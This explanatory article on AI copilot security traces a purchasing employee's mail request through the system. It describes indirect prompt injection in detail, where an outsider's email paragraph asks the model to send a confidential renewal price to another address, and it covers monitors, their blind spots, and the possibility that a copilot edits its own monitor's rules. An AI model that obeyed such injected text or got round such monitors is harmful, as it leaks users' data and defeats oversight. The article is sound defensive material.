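# Security architecture of AI copilots: components, data flow and protective monitors

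## What a copilot is made of and how a request passes through it

An AI copilot is an assistant inside a user's software that combines a language model with the user's data and with tools, and works on the user's behalf. The language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The other components are more ordinary software: a search over the user's mail and files, functions such as sending a message or booking a meeting, and a program that connects all the parts. Examples are Microsoft 365 Copilot, which helps with office work inside Word, Outlook and Teams, and GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers.

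Security research on copilots concerns these connections at least as much as the model. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count prompts, retrieval, memory, tools and even the human operators as parts of the system they study, because text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can do damage in an assistant with write access to a database.

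### Chatbots, copilots and unattended agents

A chatbot without data access is little more than a model and a text box. It works from its training, what the user types and perhaps the public web, and a bad answer stays on the screen until a person acts on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which Microsoft offers alongside its full copilot, is close to this type. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, its users cannot call up their organisation's files, mail or chats from a prompt, although they may paste text or upload a file. An uploaded file can still bring a stranger's text to the model. A chatbot of this type has no search that brings in text nobody picked out, and no tools that act on the result.

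Microsoft 365 Copilot has a button that lets users turn Work IQ, the layer that supplies their work data, on or off in the same window. According to Microsoft, when Work IQ is off, the assistant answers from the web, attached content and the user's profile and preferences.

Copilots are hard to distinguish from agents because the word "agent" has no consistent meaning. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* defines an agent broadly as a system that uses a language model and tools to complete a goal for someone. A copilot that sends mail already fits this definition. Elsewhere, Microsoft uses "agent" for narrower versions of its copilot, such as one that looks up the status of a shipment.

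For security purposes, a copilot differs from an unattended agent in that a person starts each request, waits for the result and can refuse a step. An unattended agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event, and may finish before anyone looks. Programmers can set up such automations in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that closing the application does not disable their triggers.

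Some products fall between copilots and unattended agents. Microsoft advertises Copilot Cowork as able to generate files, schedule meetings and send status updates from a single prompt, and gives it and other long-running agents a workspace for intermediate results. The user starts the work but may well be doing something else when later messages go out. According to Natanzi and Tang, agents differ from chatbots in that they hold delegated authority, keep state from one step to the next, and deal with untrusted material. A copilot with access to a mailbox has all three properties. It differs from an unattended agent only in having a person at the keyboard, and how closely that person pays attention varies.

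### The components

The user types into the interface, often a side panel in a program that is already open. Behind it, an identity service confirms who the user is and supplies the credentials under which everything else runs. Microsoft's copilot follows the organisation's usual sign-in rules, including multifactor authentication, and can access only data that the signed-in user may open.

The orchestrator is the ordinary program around the model that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and returns the answer. Some papers call it the harness. Kasper (2026), in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, points out that language models only produce text, so other software has to edit files and run commands.

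The model receives a context, which is all the text for one step: system instructions, the user's request, retrieved data, tool results and history. It returns text that may include a tool call, which is a structured request for the orchestrator to run a function, such as searching mail or sending a message. The model is the most replaceable component. *A closer look at Work IQ* (Patton, 2026) describes a choice between models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat, with other providers to follow. Staff may therefore use a different model from the one their company tested.

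A search index is a prepared catalogue of the user's data. Microsoft's version matches by meaning as well as by keyword, and passes a limited set of candidates to the later stages. The orchestrator uses the index for grounding, which means retrieving data relevant to a request and adding it to the context.

Connectors bring in data from other business systems, and Patton counts hundreds of ready-made ones. Each connector adds to the number of people whose text may reach the model. Tools carry out actions, so each new tool adds to the effects a mistaken output can have.

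Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. Patton distinguishes explicit memory, which the user creates ("remember that I prefer short answers"), from implicit memory, which Copilot infers from chat history. Implicit memory deserves more suspicion because the user probably doesn't know what Copilot has inferred, and Natanzi and Tang note that a false or malicious memory can affect later sessions.

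The answer finally reaches the display, the software that renders it with its formatting, links and citations. The display is another program that acts on text from the model.

### One request, from prompt to sent reply

Suppose an employee in a manufacturer's purchasing department manages a contract for pump parts. On Friday she asks her copilot to summarise the week's mail on the contract and to reply to the supplier with the delivery date. The copilot finds four matching messages. In the first, the supplier asks when the company expects the parts. In the second, a colleague in logistics gives the date as 14 November. In the third, a colleague in finance states the highest price the company would accept at renewal. The fourth is from an outsider with no role in the contract, who mentions the contract and includes a paragraph asking the model to send the renewal price to another address.

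The request crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees.

1. The employee types her request into a panel in her mail program. She is its only author. The text crosses from her device into the copilot service, which accepts it because the identity service has confirmed who she is.

2. The orchestrator opens a context with her request, the system instructions, descriptions of the available tools and anything relevant from memory. The copilot's vendor wrote the instructions, and the makers of the tools wrote the descriptions. The memory comes partly from her and partly from inferences about her old chats. If a tool comes from a third party, its description crosses a boundary here that she will never see.

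3. The orchestrator sends a query to the search index. The query consists of a few words that the copilot derived from her request. It crosses from the copilot service into the company's data store and carries her identity, so that the index returns only messages she could open herself.

4. The four messages come back, and the orchestrator adds them to the context. The supplier, the two colleagues and the outsider wrote them. This is the crossing on which the rest of the example turns: text from people with no authority over the copilot now sits beside text from people who have it. The outsider needed no account and no password, only the employee's address.

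5. The orchestrator sends the whole context to the model as one sequence of text. At least six parties have written parts of it by now, and the employee is one of them. The sequence crosses to whatever servers run the model, which may belong to another company.

6. The model returns a summary and a tool call. The call names a function (send a message), a recipient (the supplier) and a body that gives 14 November as the date. The model generated these words, but every author in the context may have influenced them. Here model output crosses into ordinary code that can act. If the model has followed the outsider's paragraph, the damage becomes visible at this point, as an extra recipient or as a renewal price in the body.

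7. The display renders the summary and the draft. The model's text crosses back to the employee's device, where she reads the draft and approves it.

8. The orchestrator runs the mail tool with her authority. The reply crosses from the company to the supplier, whose mail program shows her as the sender. She cannot reliably call it back.

The outsider's message had already crossed one boundary when the company's mail system delivered it. A mail filter may have checked it then for viruses and fraud aimed at people, but a paragraph of polite English addressed to a language model contains neither. A monitor is a component that inspects text or an action and allows, blocks, changes or records it. One could be placed at several of the later crossings, and the information available to it would differ considerably between them.

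### How two real products differ from the example

Microsoft's published flow for Microsoft 365 Copilot is shorter, with four stages. The user enters a prompt in an app. Copilot preprocesses the prompt by grounding it in data from Microsoft Graph, the company's common interface to an organisation's mail, files, chats and meetings. It sends the grounded prompt to the model, then returns the response to the app and the user. These stages correspond to steps 1 to 7 of the example, but the published flow omits the orchestrator's own additions in step 2.

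The version for Copilot Chat, which Microsoft says uses the same orchestrator, adds checks for harmful content throughout the process and logs the prompt and response before the user sees the answer. It also has a boundary that the pump-parts example lacks. When a question calls for public information, Copilot Chat sends a few search words to Bing, whose servers are outside the Microsoft 365 service. Those words do not include the user's name or the organisation's identifier, but they may include terms from an uploaded file.

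The four-stage flow ends when the answer reaches the user, so it omits step 8. In Outlook, Microsoft's copilot writes a draft that the user must approve and send herself. Microsoft also describes a general requirement for user approval of privileged actions and of actions that could alter content or send it out. Copilot Cowork sends status updates from a single prompt, which makes sending part of the request. The two arrangements differ in whether the employee in the example must have a chance to catch the effects of the outsider's paragraph before anything leaves the company.

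Microsoft's documentation says that customer data stays within the "Microsoft 365 service boundary". This commitment covers where data resides and which policies govern it, but not who wrote it. The outsider's message has been inside that boundary since delivery, as has the note from finance.

The order and location of the steps can vary between copilots. Microsoft (2025) divides GitHub Copilot into three parts: an extension on the programmer's computer that collects the prompt and relevant code, a cloud proxy that handles authentication and security checks, and the model behind the proxy. In Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*, one set of filters examines the prompt before it reaches the model, and another checks the generated code after the model produces it.

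The flow is also a loop. Kasper's *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes how the harness builds a prompt from the instructions, the history and all tool results so far, sends it to the model and looks for tool calls in the response. If it finds any, it runs them, adds the results and repeats the process. Steps 4 to 6 of the example may repeat dozens of times in one programming task. Each round can bring in text from new authors, such as a file by an unknown contributor or the contents of a web page. With Copilot's built-in web fetch, the programmer approves the visit to an address but is not prompted again to review the returned content before the model uses it.

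The tools may run on a remote host, in the cloud, or on the programmer's own machine with the credentials available there. Review can come later than in the mail example. Microsoft warns that the copilot may save its edits before the programmer looks at them. Unlike a sent message, a saved edit can usually be reversed, but a command that has run may have had effects outside the project folder.

### Instructions and data in one stream

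In all three cases the orchestrator can identify the source of each piece of the context, including the outsider's message, which it fetched itself. But even if the handover in step 5 includes this information, nothing forces the model to take it into account.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next given all those before it. System instructions, tool descriptions, the employee's request and the four messages arrive as a single sequence of tokens. Microsoft (2026) makes the same point about coding copilots, where the model takes in the system prompt, tool descriptions, workspace and programmer's request together, and even the operating system's name or a directory path influences the code it generates. The orchestrator can mark where a message begins and ends, but these marks are also tokens, and training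 only makes the model more likely to treat the marked text as intended. Natanzi and Tang trace the problem to natural language, which in these systems serves as data, instruction, policy, evidence and plan at the same time.

This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which an outsider places text in data the copilot reads and the model treats it as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types the manipulative text. The indirect attack can come through any source an outsider can influence, including web pages, shared documents, tool results and, as models accept other kinds of input, images and sound. OWASP, an open project that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications of this type.

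The definition is hard to apply. Suppose the supplier's message ends with "I am on leave from Monday, so please send the date to my colleague", followed by an address. This is an instruction from an outsider, and it would change where the reply goes, but the employee would probably want the copilot to take it into account, or at least to ask her. The outsider's request to send the renewal price to another address has almost the same grammar. The two differ in whether the instruction falls within what the employee wanted done, which cannot be determined from the text of the message. Microsoft comes close to conceding this when it observes that any text in a model's input is included to influence the output. The copilot could not reply to the supplier if it had to keep the supplier's message from affecting what it wrote.

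Better models may not eliminate prompt injection. Microsoft calls the risk inherent and attributes it to the probabilistic nature of language models, the randomness with which they generate text and their flexibility with language. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the problem with SQL injection, as many security engineers do. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. This works because a database engine treats commands and values as different things. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such built-in distinction,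 so attempts to add one through training or markers cannot separate instructions from data in the same way.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority manipulates into using its authority on their behalf. The copilot fits this description because it can read the note from finance and send mail in the employee's name, while the outsider can do neither. Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit its consequences, so a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

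The two explanations differ slightly, and the NCSC's is stronger because it rests on the lack of separation between instructions and data. Randomness seems to be a side issue. A model that always gave the same output for the same input would still receive the outsider's paragraph and the employee's request in one sequence, so a given injection would either always work or always fail. The NCSC's argument is based on how present models work and is not a proof. David C writes only that injection "may never be totally mitigated", and a model with a separate channel for instructions might avoid the problem. The model's weakness also doesn't determine what the rest of the system does, because the orchestrator can refuse to carry out a tool call however confident the model's output sounds.

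### What can go wrong, and two ways of defending

A successful injection can do two main kinds of harm. One is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider. In the example, the renewal price would leak and the company would lose much of its bargaining position. Nearly every copilot is exposed to this danger, because it requires only private data in the context and a way out through a tool or the display. Microsoft says it closed one such route at the display layer after an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported it.

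The other harm is an unintended action on the user's behalf, and its extent depends on the copilot's tools. A copilot that can only draft text can do little on its own. One that can send mail might write to the employee's colleagues in her name, and checks for forged senders wouldn't catch the message because it would come from her account. In the worst case, according to David C, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the same tools would allow. A single message can cause both harms, for example by sending the renewal price to a stranger.

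Many injections do neither. The model may ignore the outsider's paragraph, or mention in the summary that one message contains an odd request. Microsoft treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security. This is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, though a distorted summary might still harm the employee. If the outsider's text led the copilot to report the wrong delivery date, no data would have leaked, but the supplier would still get a false answer.

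Defences can be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic defence is a rule enforced by ordinary code that holds whatever the model outputs. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier, makes a failure less likely but cannot rule it out. For the pump-parts request, a deterministic defence might be a check in the mail tool that accepts only addresses from the supplier's contact record, which would always block a message to the stranger. A probabilistic defence might be a classifier that scores each retrieved message for text aimed at a model. It could catch the outsider's paragraph before the model receives it, but it could also miss the paragraph because of unusual phrasing.

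It will stop nothing else, however. If the model puts the renewal price into the reply to the supplier, the message still goes out because the address is on the list. A deterministic defence guarantees only what its rule states, so its worth depends on whether somebody thought of the right rule. Some failures have no obvious rule. For example, code cannot in general establish that a summary is faithful to four e-mails. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but admits that detecting injections deterministically remains an open research problem. Natanzi and Tang likewise want deterministic controls wherever a security property can be expressed outside the model, and probabilistic ones for the rest.

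A line in the system instructions that tells the model never to obey text in retrieved mail is a probabilistic measure, even though it is worded as a rule, because the model receives it as part of the same context as the mail. Microsoft makes this point in its advice to programmers: "Instructions guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary."

The employee's approval in step 7 is harder to classify. The gate itself is deterministic, because ordinary code holds the message until she clicks and no output of the model can click for her. Her judgement is less reliable. Reading a three-paragraph draft on a Friday afternoon, she could miss the renewal price if it appeared in half a line of the second paragraph.

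## What the copilot is allowed to read and do

How much the employee has to catch in that draft depends on what the copilot could read and whose permissions it used.

### Whose permissions the copilot uses

Microsoft 365 Copilot works by delegated authority, which means it acts with the permissions of the employee using it, so the query in step 3 of the pump-parts request carries the employee's identity. The alternative is a service account, which is the software's own identity, with a single set of permissions that an administrator chooses for all users.

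With delegated authority, the copilot can read the employee's whole mailbox and every file shared with her, and it can send mail as her. The outsider's paragraph can make the copilot use any of this access but cannot extend it. Microsoft presents this limit as a way to contain prompt injection, and it does keep the paragraph from reaching payroll files that the employee cannot open. But the access is still broad, covering the finance note and probably thousands of messages unrelated to pump parts.

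Suppose instead that the manufacturer gave the copilot a service account that can read every mailbox in the purchasing department, because the copilot has to serve everyone there. The data store then accepts any query from the copilot, no matter who typed the request. Only the copilot's own code limits the search to the employee's mail, and a mistake in that code would let the outsider reach her colleagues' messages too. But a service account can have less access than an employee, and one that could open only a shared mailbox for supplier correspondence would not have retrieved the finance note from the employee's inbox.

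Delegated authority also makes it harder to tell who acted. If the copilot sends the renewal price to a stranger, the mail log may show only that the employee sent it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends giving an agent its own identity, tied to the person it works for and to the task. The system creates a token for the task and exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific resource and action. The employee's request might produce one credential for reading this week's mail on the contract and another for sending a single message to the supplier.

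The reason OpenAI gives is that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there. OpenAI's example is an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The payment checks pass if the agent is allowed to pay this vendor and the amount is within its limit. But renewing the subscription means entering into a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

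These narrow credentials apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The employee's own permissions are an upper limit for her copilot and far exceed that minimum. The minimum is hard to find because someone has to set the scope before the model has read the mail. Limiting the copilot to messages exchanged with the supplier would exclude the finance note, but also the logistics note that gives the delivery date. Limiting it by subject would let it read both notes.

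### The confused deputy

David C's image of the model as a confused deputy comes from an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

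Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It ran with the user's permissions and others granted by its licence, and it had no way to specify which to use for each file. He rejects the obvious fix, checking file names, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. The operators tried a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

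His solution was capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot give one to the compiler.

The outsider in the pump-parts example is in the same position as Tymshare's user. Suppose the finance note had not been among the four messages, and the model followed the outsider's paragraph and searched for the renewal price. The data store would compare the employee's identity with the permissions on the note. She is allowed to read it, so the check would pass, correctly by its own rules. The check takes only an identity and an item as inputs, not the author of the text that led to the search. The orchestrator could not reliably identify that author, because the model's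 output does not show which part of the context produced the search.

A mail tool built on Hardy's principle would not accept addresses. The orchestrator would give the model a reference to the supplier's thread. The model could reply only through that reference, so the stranger's address would have no effect. As with a list of permitted addresses, the model could still give the supplier the renewal price in the body of the reply.

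In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from such attacks and related it to information-flow integrity, roughly the requirement that untrusted data must not influence trusted actions. To enforce that requirement, a copilot would have to track where its data came from.

### What each control compares

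Several controls decide what can reach the context, and they work from different information.

| Control | What it compares | Effect on the pump-parts request |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | The circumstances of the sign-in, such as the device, with the organisation's conditions | Admits the employee; does not distinguish between messages |
| Permission-filtered search | The user's identity with the permissions on each item | Returns all four messages, because all are in her mailbox |
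| Restricted search | The SharePoint site that holds a file with a list of permitted sites | None, because the messages are not on a SharePoint site |
| Encrypting sensitivity label | The usage rights the label grants with the rights the copilot needs | Withholds the finance note if its label denies the right to extract text |
| Data loss prevention rule | An item's label, or another property such as external origin, with the conditions in the rule | Depends on the rule: may withhold the finance note, or all mail from outside |

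The first control is Microsoft's conditional access, which lets an organisation require, for example, that the employee's laptop comply with its device policy before she can use Copilot. Restricted search covers SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal sites.

A sensitivity label is a marking such as "Confidential" that an author or an automatic rule attaches to a file or message. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules restrict what people and software may do with sensitive content. Microsoft supplies both through Purview, its data protection suite. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) distinguishes permissions, which determine whether an employee may read a file, from DLP rules for Copilot, which determine whether the model may process it. These rules do not change the employee's access.

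A file marked "Highly Confidential" can enter Copilot's context like any other unless its label encrypts it and withholds the extraction right, or another setting or rule excludes it. Withholding that right works in every program, but people also lose the right to copy from the file. A DLP rule affects only Copilot, though Bertram warns that a DLP block does not cover citations or files that a user drags into the prompt. Another label setting stops Copilot from using the file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not in Teams or Copilot Chat.

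DLP rules can also filter messages by origin. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft mentions rules that exclude external emails from grounding. Such a rule would keep the outsider's paragraph out of the context whatever its wording, but it would also keep out the supplier's question. The employee would then have to tell the copilot what the supplier asked, although the copilot could still find the delivery date in the note from logistics.

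Rules that match labels do not cover unlabelled content, and a colleague in finance may well not label a quick message that contains a price. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) describes a planned control for this case in Copilot Cowork, with release estimated for January 2027. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label among their sources. Kusenberg (2026) points out in *Copilot Created the Document* that this classifies the output but does not stop Copilot from processing the input.

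### Old sharing and out-of-date indexes

Permission-filtered search protects documents only if the permissions are correct. Bertram describes an analyst who can open a document library containing board papers because someone added a project group to it three years ago. The analyst may never have known the papers were there, but when he asks Copilot about the latest quarter, he gets a summary of them.

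The copilot has not broken any access rule here. Before it was introduced, the analyst had to know that the library existed or guess the right search words. The copilot searches everything he can open, by meaning, whenever he asks a question. Microsoft acknowledges that overshared content can affect Copilot's results and increase risk. In the pump-parts case, if finance had once shared a folder of negotiation plans with the whole purchasing department, the employee's questions could lead the copilot to retrieve those plans, and so could the outsider's paragraph.

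The lasting fix is to remove the old access, but someone has to review it site by site. Restricted search is quicker, because an administrator only lists the sites that Copilot may use. A related feature, Restricted Content Discovery, lets the administrator hide particular sites from Copilot. Both leave the underlying permission in place, so the analyst can still open the board papers himself.

Search results can be wrong even when permissions at the source are correct, because the index often holds its own copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. Suppose finance withdraws the employee's access to a folder at 10:00 and the index picks up the change at 10:30. A search at 10:10 checks her identity against the old permissions and returns the file. One change can also affect many entries, because removing a person from a group alters her access to everything shared with that group.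 Other business systems may express permissions in their own way, and a connector can lose an exception when it translates them.

Developers can instead check each search result against the source's current permissions when the query runs. This closes most of the gap but slows the search. If the source is unreachable, the check fails, and developers must choose whether to fail open, returning the file unchecked, or fail closed, leaving it out. Neither approach removes text that the copilot has already retrieved, so a passage may remain in the chat history or in memory after the employee has lost access to the folder it came from.

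### A rule that did not apply

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential mail that customers' DLP rules should have kept from it. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft's advisory of 3 February attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* gives that date as the start of the problem, but Office 365 IT Pros wondered whether the error had been there all along.

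Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and later told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that it had deployed a configuration update to customers worldwide. It did not disclose how many organisations the error had affected. After the fix reached its own system, Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The user may therefore learn that a message exists even when the rule works.

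Microsoft told the press that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the users had written the messages themselves. Microsoft also claimed that data protection policies had "remained intact". That is hard to square with what happened, because although the permission filter worked, the DLP policy that should have excluded the messages did not take effect.

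If the employee in the example had answered the finance note and repeated the price in a labelled reply, that reply would have been in her Sent Items. She is allowed to read it, but the DLP rule is meant to keep it out of a context that might also contain a stranger's text. Although such a rule is a deterministic defence, the code that enforces it can still have bugs. Office 365 IT Pros observed that mail in Sent Items seems an easy case to test before release.

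### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Each of these controls checks a single sign-in or item, but the danger in the pump-parts request comes from a combination of capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. He argues that people who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by never having all three at once.

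Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session begins with an empty context. An agent that needs all three properties in one session must not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

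Including "change state" extends the rule beyond data theft to actions such as deleting files. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because his own version covered only data theft. Later, posting as simonw, he objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as "safe". An assistant without any private data can still do harm if a web page leads it to delete or publish something. He saw no way to add this exception without making the rule less simple.

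The pump-parts request needs all three properties because the copilot reads mail from outside the company, has access to a private mailbox and sends a reply. Meta's leading example, an assistant called Email-Bot, is nearly identical to this case, and Meta considers removing each property in turn.

To keep out untrusted content, the copilot would read mail only from a list of trusted senders. The attack in the example fails if the supplier is on the list and the outsider is not. But an attack could still get through if the supplier's staff forwarded text from others or an intruder took over the supplier's account. The copilot would also ignore every new business contact until someone approved the address. Removing access to private data makes no sense for a copilot whose job is to read the employee's mail.

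The remaining ability is sending messages, which Meta accepts if the agent writes only to trusted recipients or a person validates the draft first. A copilot that waits for the employee's approval therefore complies with the rule, though Meta admits that users may approve drafts without checking them.

Developers could also split the work between sessions. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through, provided that no attack can complete the chain from untrusted input through private data to an outside effect. One session, unable to send anything, might read the four messages and pass on a single value. Ordinary code would check that the value is a date, and a new session that has never received the mail would write to the supplier. This check would block an outsider's instructions but not a wrong date. The second session also cannot respond to anything else the supplier wrote,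 and the developer must have foreseen that this request comes down to a date.

The rule permits a copilot to have all three properties if it is supervised. The usual objection is that useful copilots need all three, and Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will not fit the rule easily, such as background work where asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests to make it harder to steal data through an injection. In his collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison praises it for using mechanisms that do not depend on a model's judgement. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who said that users of the mode lose some functionality and that it is "not meant for everyone".

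Complying with the rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes, as Meta also says. Even if no outsider had written, the model might have included the highest acceptable price in its reply to the supplier as a relevant detail. OpenAI therefore treats access to sensitive data combined with the ability to send data externally as a disclosure path, without requiring a third element.

The rule is meant to last only until models can reliably resist injection, and Anthropic has suggested that some of its products are near this point. In August 2026 it published a test of its programming agent, Claude Code, by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The agent ran in a mode where automatic checks replace many of the user's approvals. None of 720 attacks across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep agents away from data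 and tools that could do harm.

His caution seems right for a mail copilot. Even if the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Attackers also choose their methods after seeing which ones fail, and the test covered programming work rather than an inbox that any stranger can write to.

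## Where a monitor can attach and what it can see from there

As long as a model may follow a stranger's instructions, separate software called a monitor has to check what goes into it and what comes out. A monitor may block, change or only record what it inspects. It can act only on data that passes through the point where it is attached, and it has to base its decisions on the information available there.

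### What counts as a monitor

A permission check compares only an identity with an item, so it cannot stop a confused deputy. In Microsoft's example, an agent can safely use a Slack credential to post a meeting summary, but the same credential becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. The permission check returns the same result in both cases. A monitor can take the message and the agent's earlier steps into account if it receives them.

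A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach. It sets these limits in advance and does not examine what the process does within them. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the company's mail service would keep the copilot from uploading the renewal price to a stranger's website, but not from emailing it to the same stranger.

A system prompt is not a monitor at all, because it only guides the model and no code enforces it.

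A mail tool that accepts only addresses from the supplier's contact record is a monitor, although it resembles a permission list, because it checks each message's recipient and blocks the message if the address is not in the record. The company could also keep mail from reaching the stranger with a permission, by giving the copilot a credential that the mail server accepts only for messages to the supplier. But developers could extend the monitor, for example to also block replies to the supplier once the finance note is in the context, and the credential cannot enforce that condition.

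### The reference monitor

The classical standard for such components comes from the US Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. An expert panel studied the threat from a user with a legitimate account who writes a program to get at other people's data. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list can be a matrix with users and programs as rows, the things they might use as columns, and entries such as "read" or "write".

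Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the system has to suspend the mechanism for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial computer of the time, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was too large to meet the requirements, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several teams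 had already broken into it.

The access matrix would not help much with the pump-parts request, because the employee is authorised to do everything the outsider wants done. Anderson's three requirements are more useful. A rule that compares a recipient with a contact record takes a few lines of code, which a careful programmer can check in full. A trained classifier cannot meet the third requirement, however well it performs, because nobody can test it on every message a stranger might write. Tampering is a particular concern with programming copilots, because a copilot that can edit files on the programmer's computer may be able to change its monitor's rules if they are stored in one of those files.

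Anderson also doubted the value of testing by attack. He argued that when a team tries to break into a system and fails, the only conclusion is that its security is unknown. Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attacks on Claude Code do give a statistical upper limit on the success rate of attacks of the same kind, but Anderson was concerned with opponents who look for the one flaw the testers missed.

### Blocking and recording

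A blocking monitor holds an action until it decides whether to allow it, while a recording monitor lets the action proceed and records it for later review. Microsoft Defender, a security suite, does both for agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft, it collects the agents' audit logs, watches them for suspicious activity, and can block harmful actions in real time.

According to Microsoft (2026), Defender's blocking mode decides whether to allow each tool invocation before it runs. If Defender finds the prompt suspicious, the tool does not run, the user receives a notice, and Microsoft says an alert appears in the security team's portal.

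Copilot Studio can also send data to an outside monitor. Microsoft says that, before the agent begins to act, the monitor receives the user's prompt, the chat history, the tools with their input values, and identifiers for the agent, the user and the organisation. Microsoft's list does not mention retrieved documents or messages. With only this information, a monitor might have to assess an email to a stranger without seeing the paragraph that prompted it. It could still detect that the employee had asked for a reply to the supplier and that the address was not the supplier's.

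A blocking monitor delays every action, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. Developers also have to decide what happens when the monitor does not respond. A recording monitor avoids these problems and can compare events over several weeks, but it cannot recall a sent message. It makes more sense for actions that someone can reverse, such as saving an edit to a file, than for sending the reply to the supplier.

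### Eight interception points

In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open format in which an organisation specifies where to check an agent and which rule to apply at each point. Until then, Microsoft argues, developers had scattered these rules across system prompts, application code and the extension points of various programming frameworks, so security teams had no single place to read or change them. General policy engines already existed, but they don't model an agent's loop, so they can't determine when to run a check.

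ACS defines eight interception points. In the pump-parts request they would fall as follows.

| Interception point | What a rule can inspect | In the pump-parts request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent startup | Configuration and environment | The copilot's settings, before the employee types anything |
| Input | The user's request | Her request for a summary and a reply (step 1) |
| Before the model call | The full context, including tool definitions | Her request, the instructions and all four messages (step 5) |
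| After the model call | The model's response, before the orchestrator acts on it | The summary and the proposed reply (step 6) |
| Before the tool call | The tool's name and parameters | The send function, the recipient and the body (before step 8) |
| After the tool call | The tool's result, before it enters the context | The mail tool's confirmation that the reply has gone |
| Output | The final response to the user | The summary on her screen (step 7) |
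| Agent shutdown | End-of-session data | A closing record of the session |

Where a rule can check the mail search in step 3 depends on how developers build the search. In the example, the orchestrator runs it before the model has done anything. If the search is a tool, a rule can inspect the query before it runs and the four messages when they come back. If it is a fixed stage of the orchestrator, a rule can first inspect the outsider's paragraph just before the model call, when it is a small part of a long context. Both checks happen early enough to keep the paragraph from the model, but a rule that receives the search result on its own has less text to examine, and removing one message is easier there than from an assembled context.

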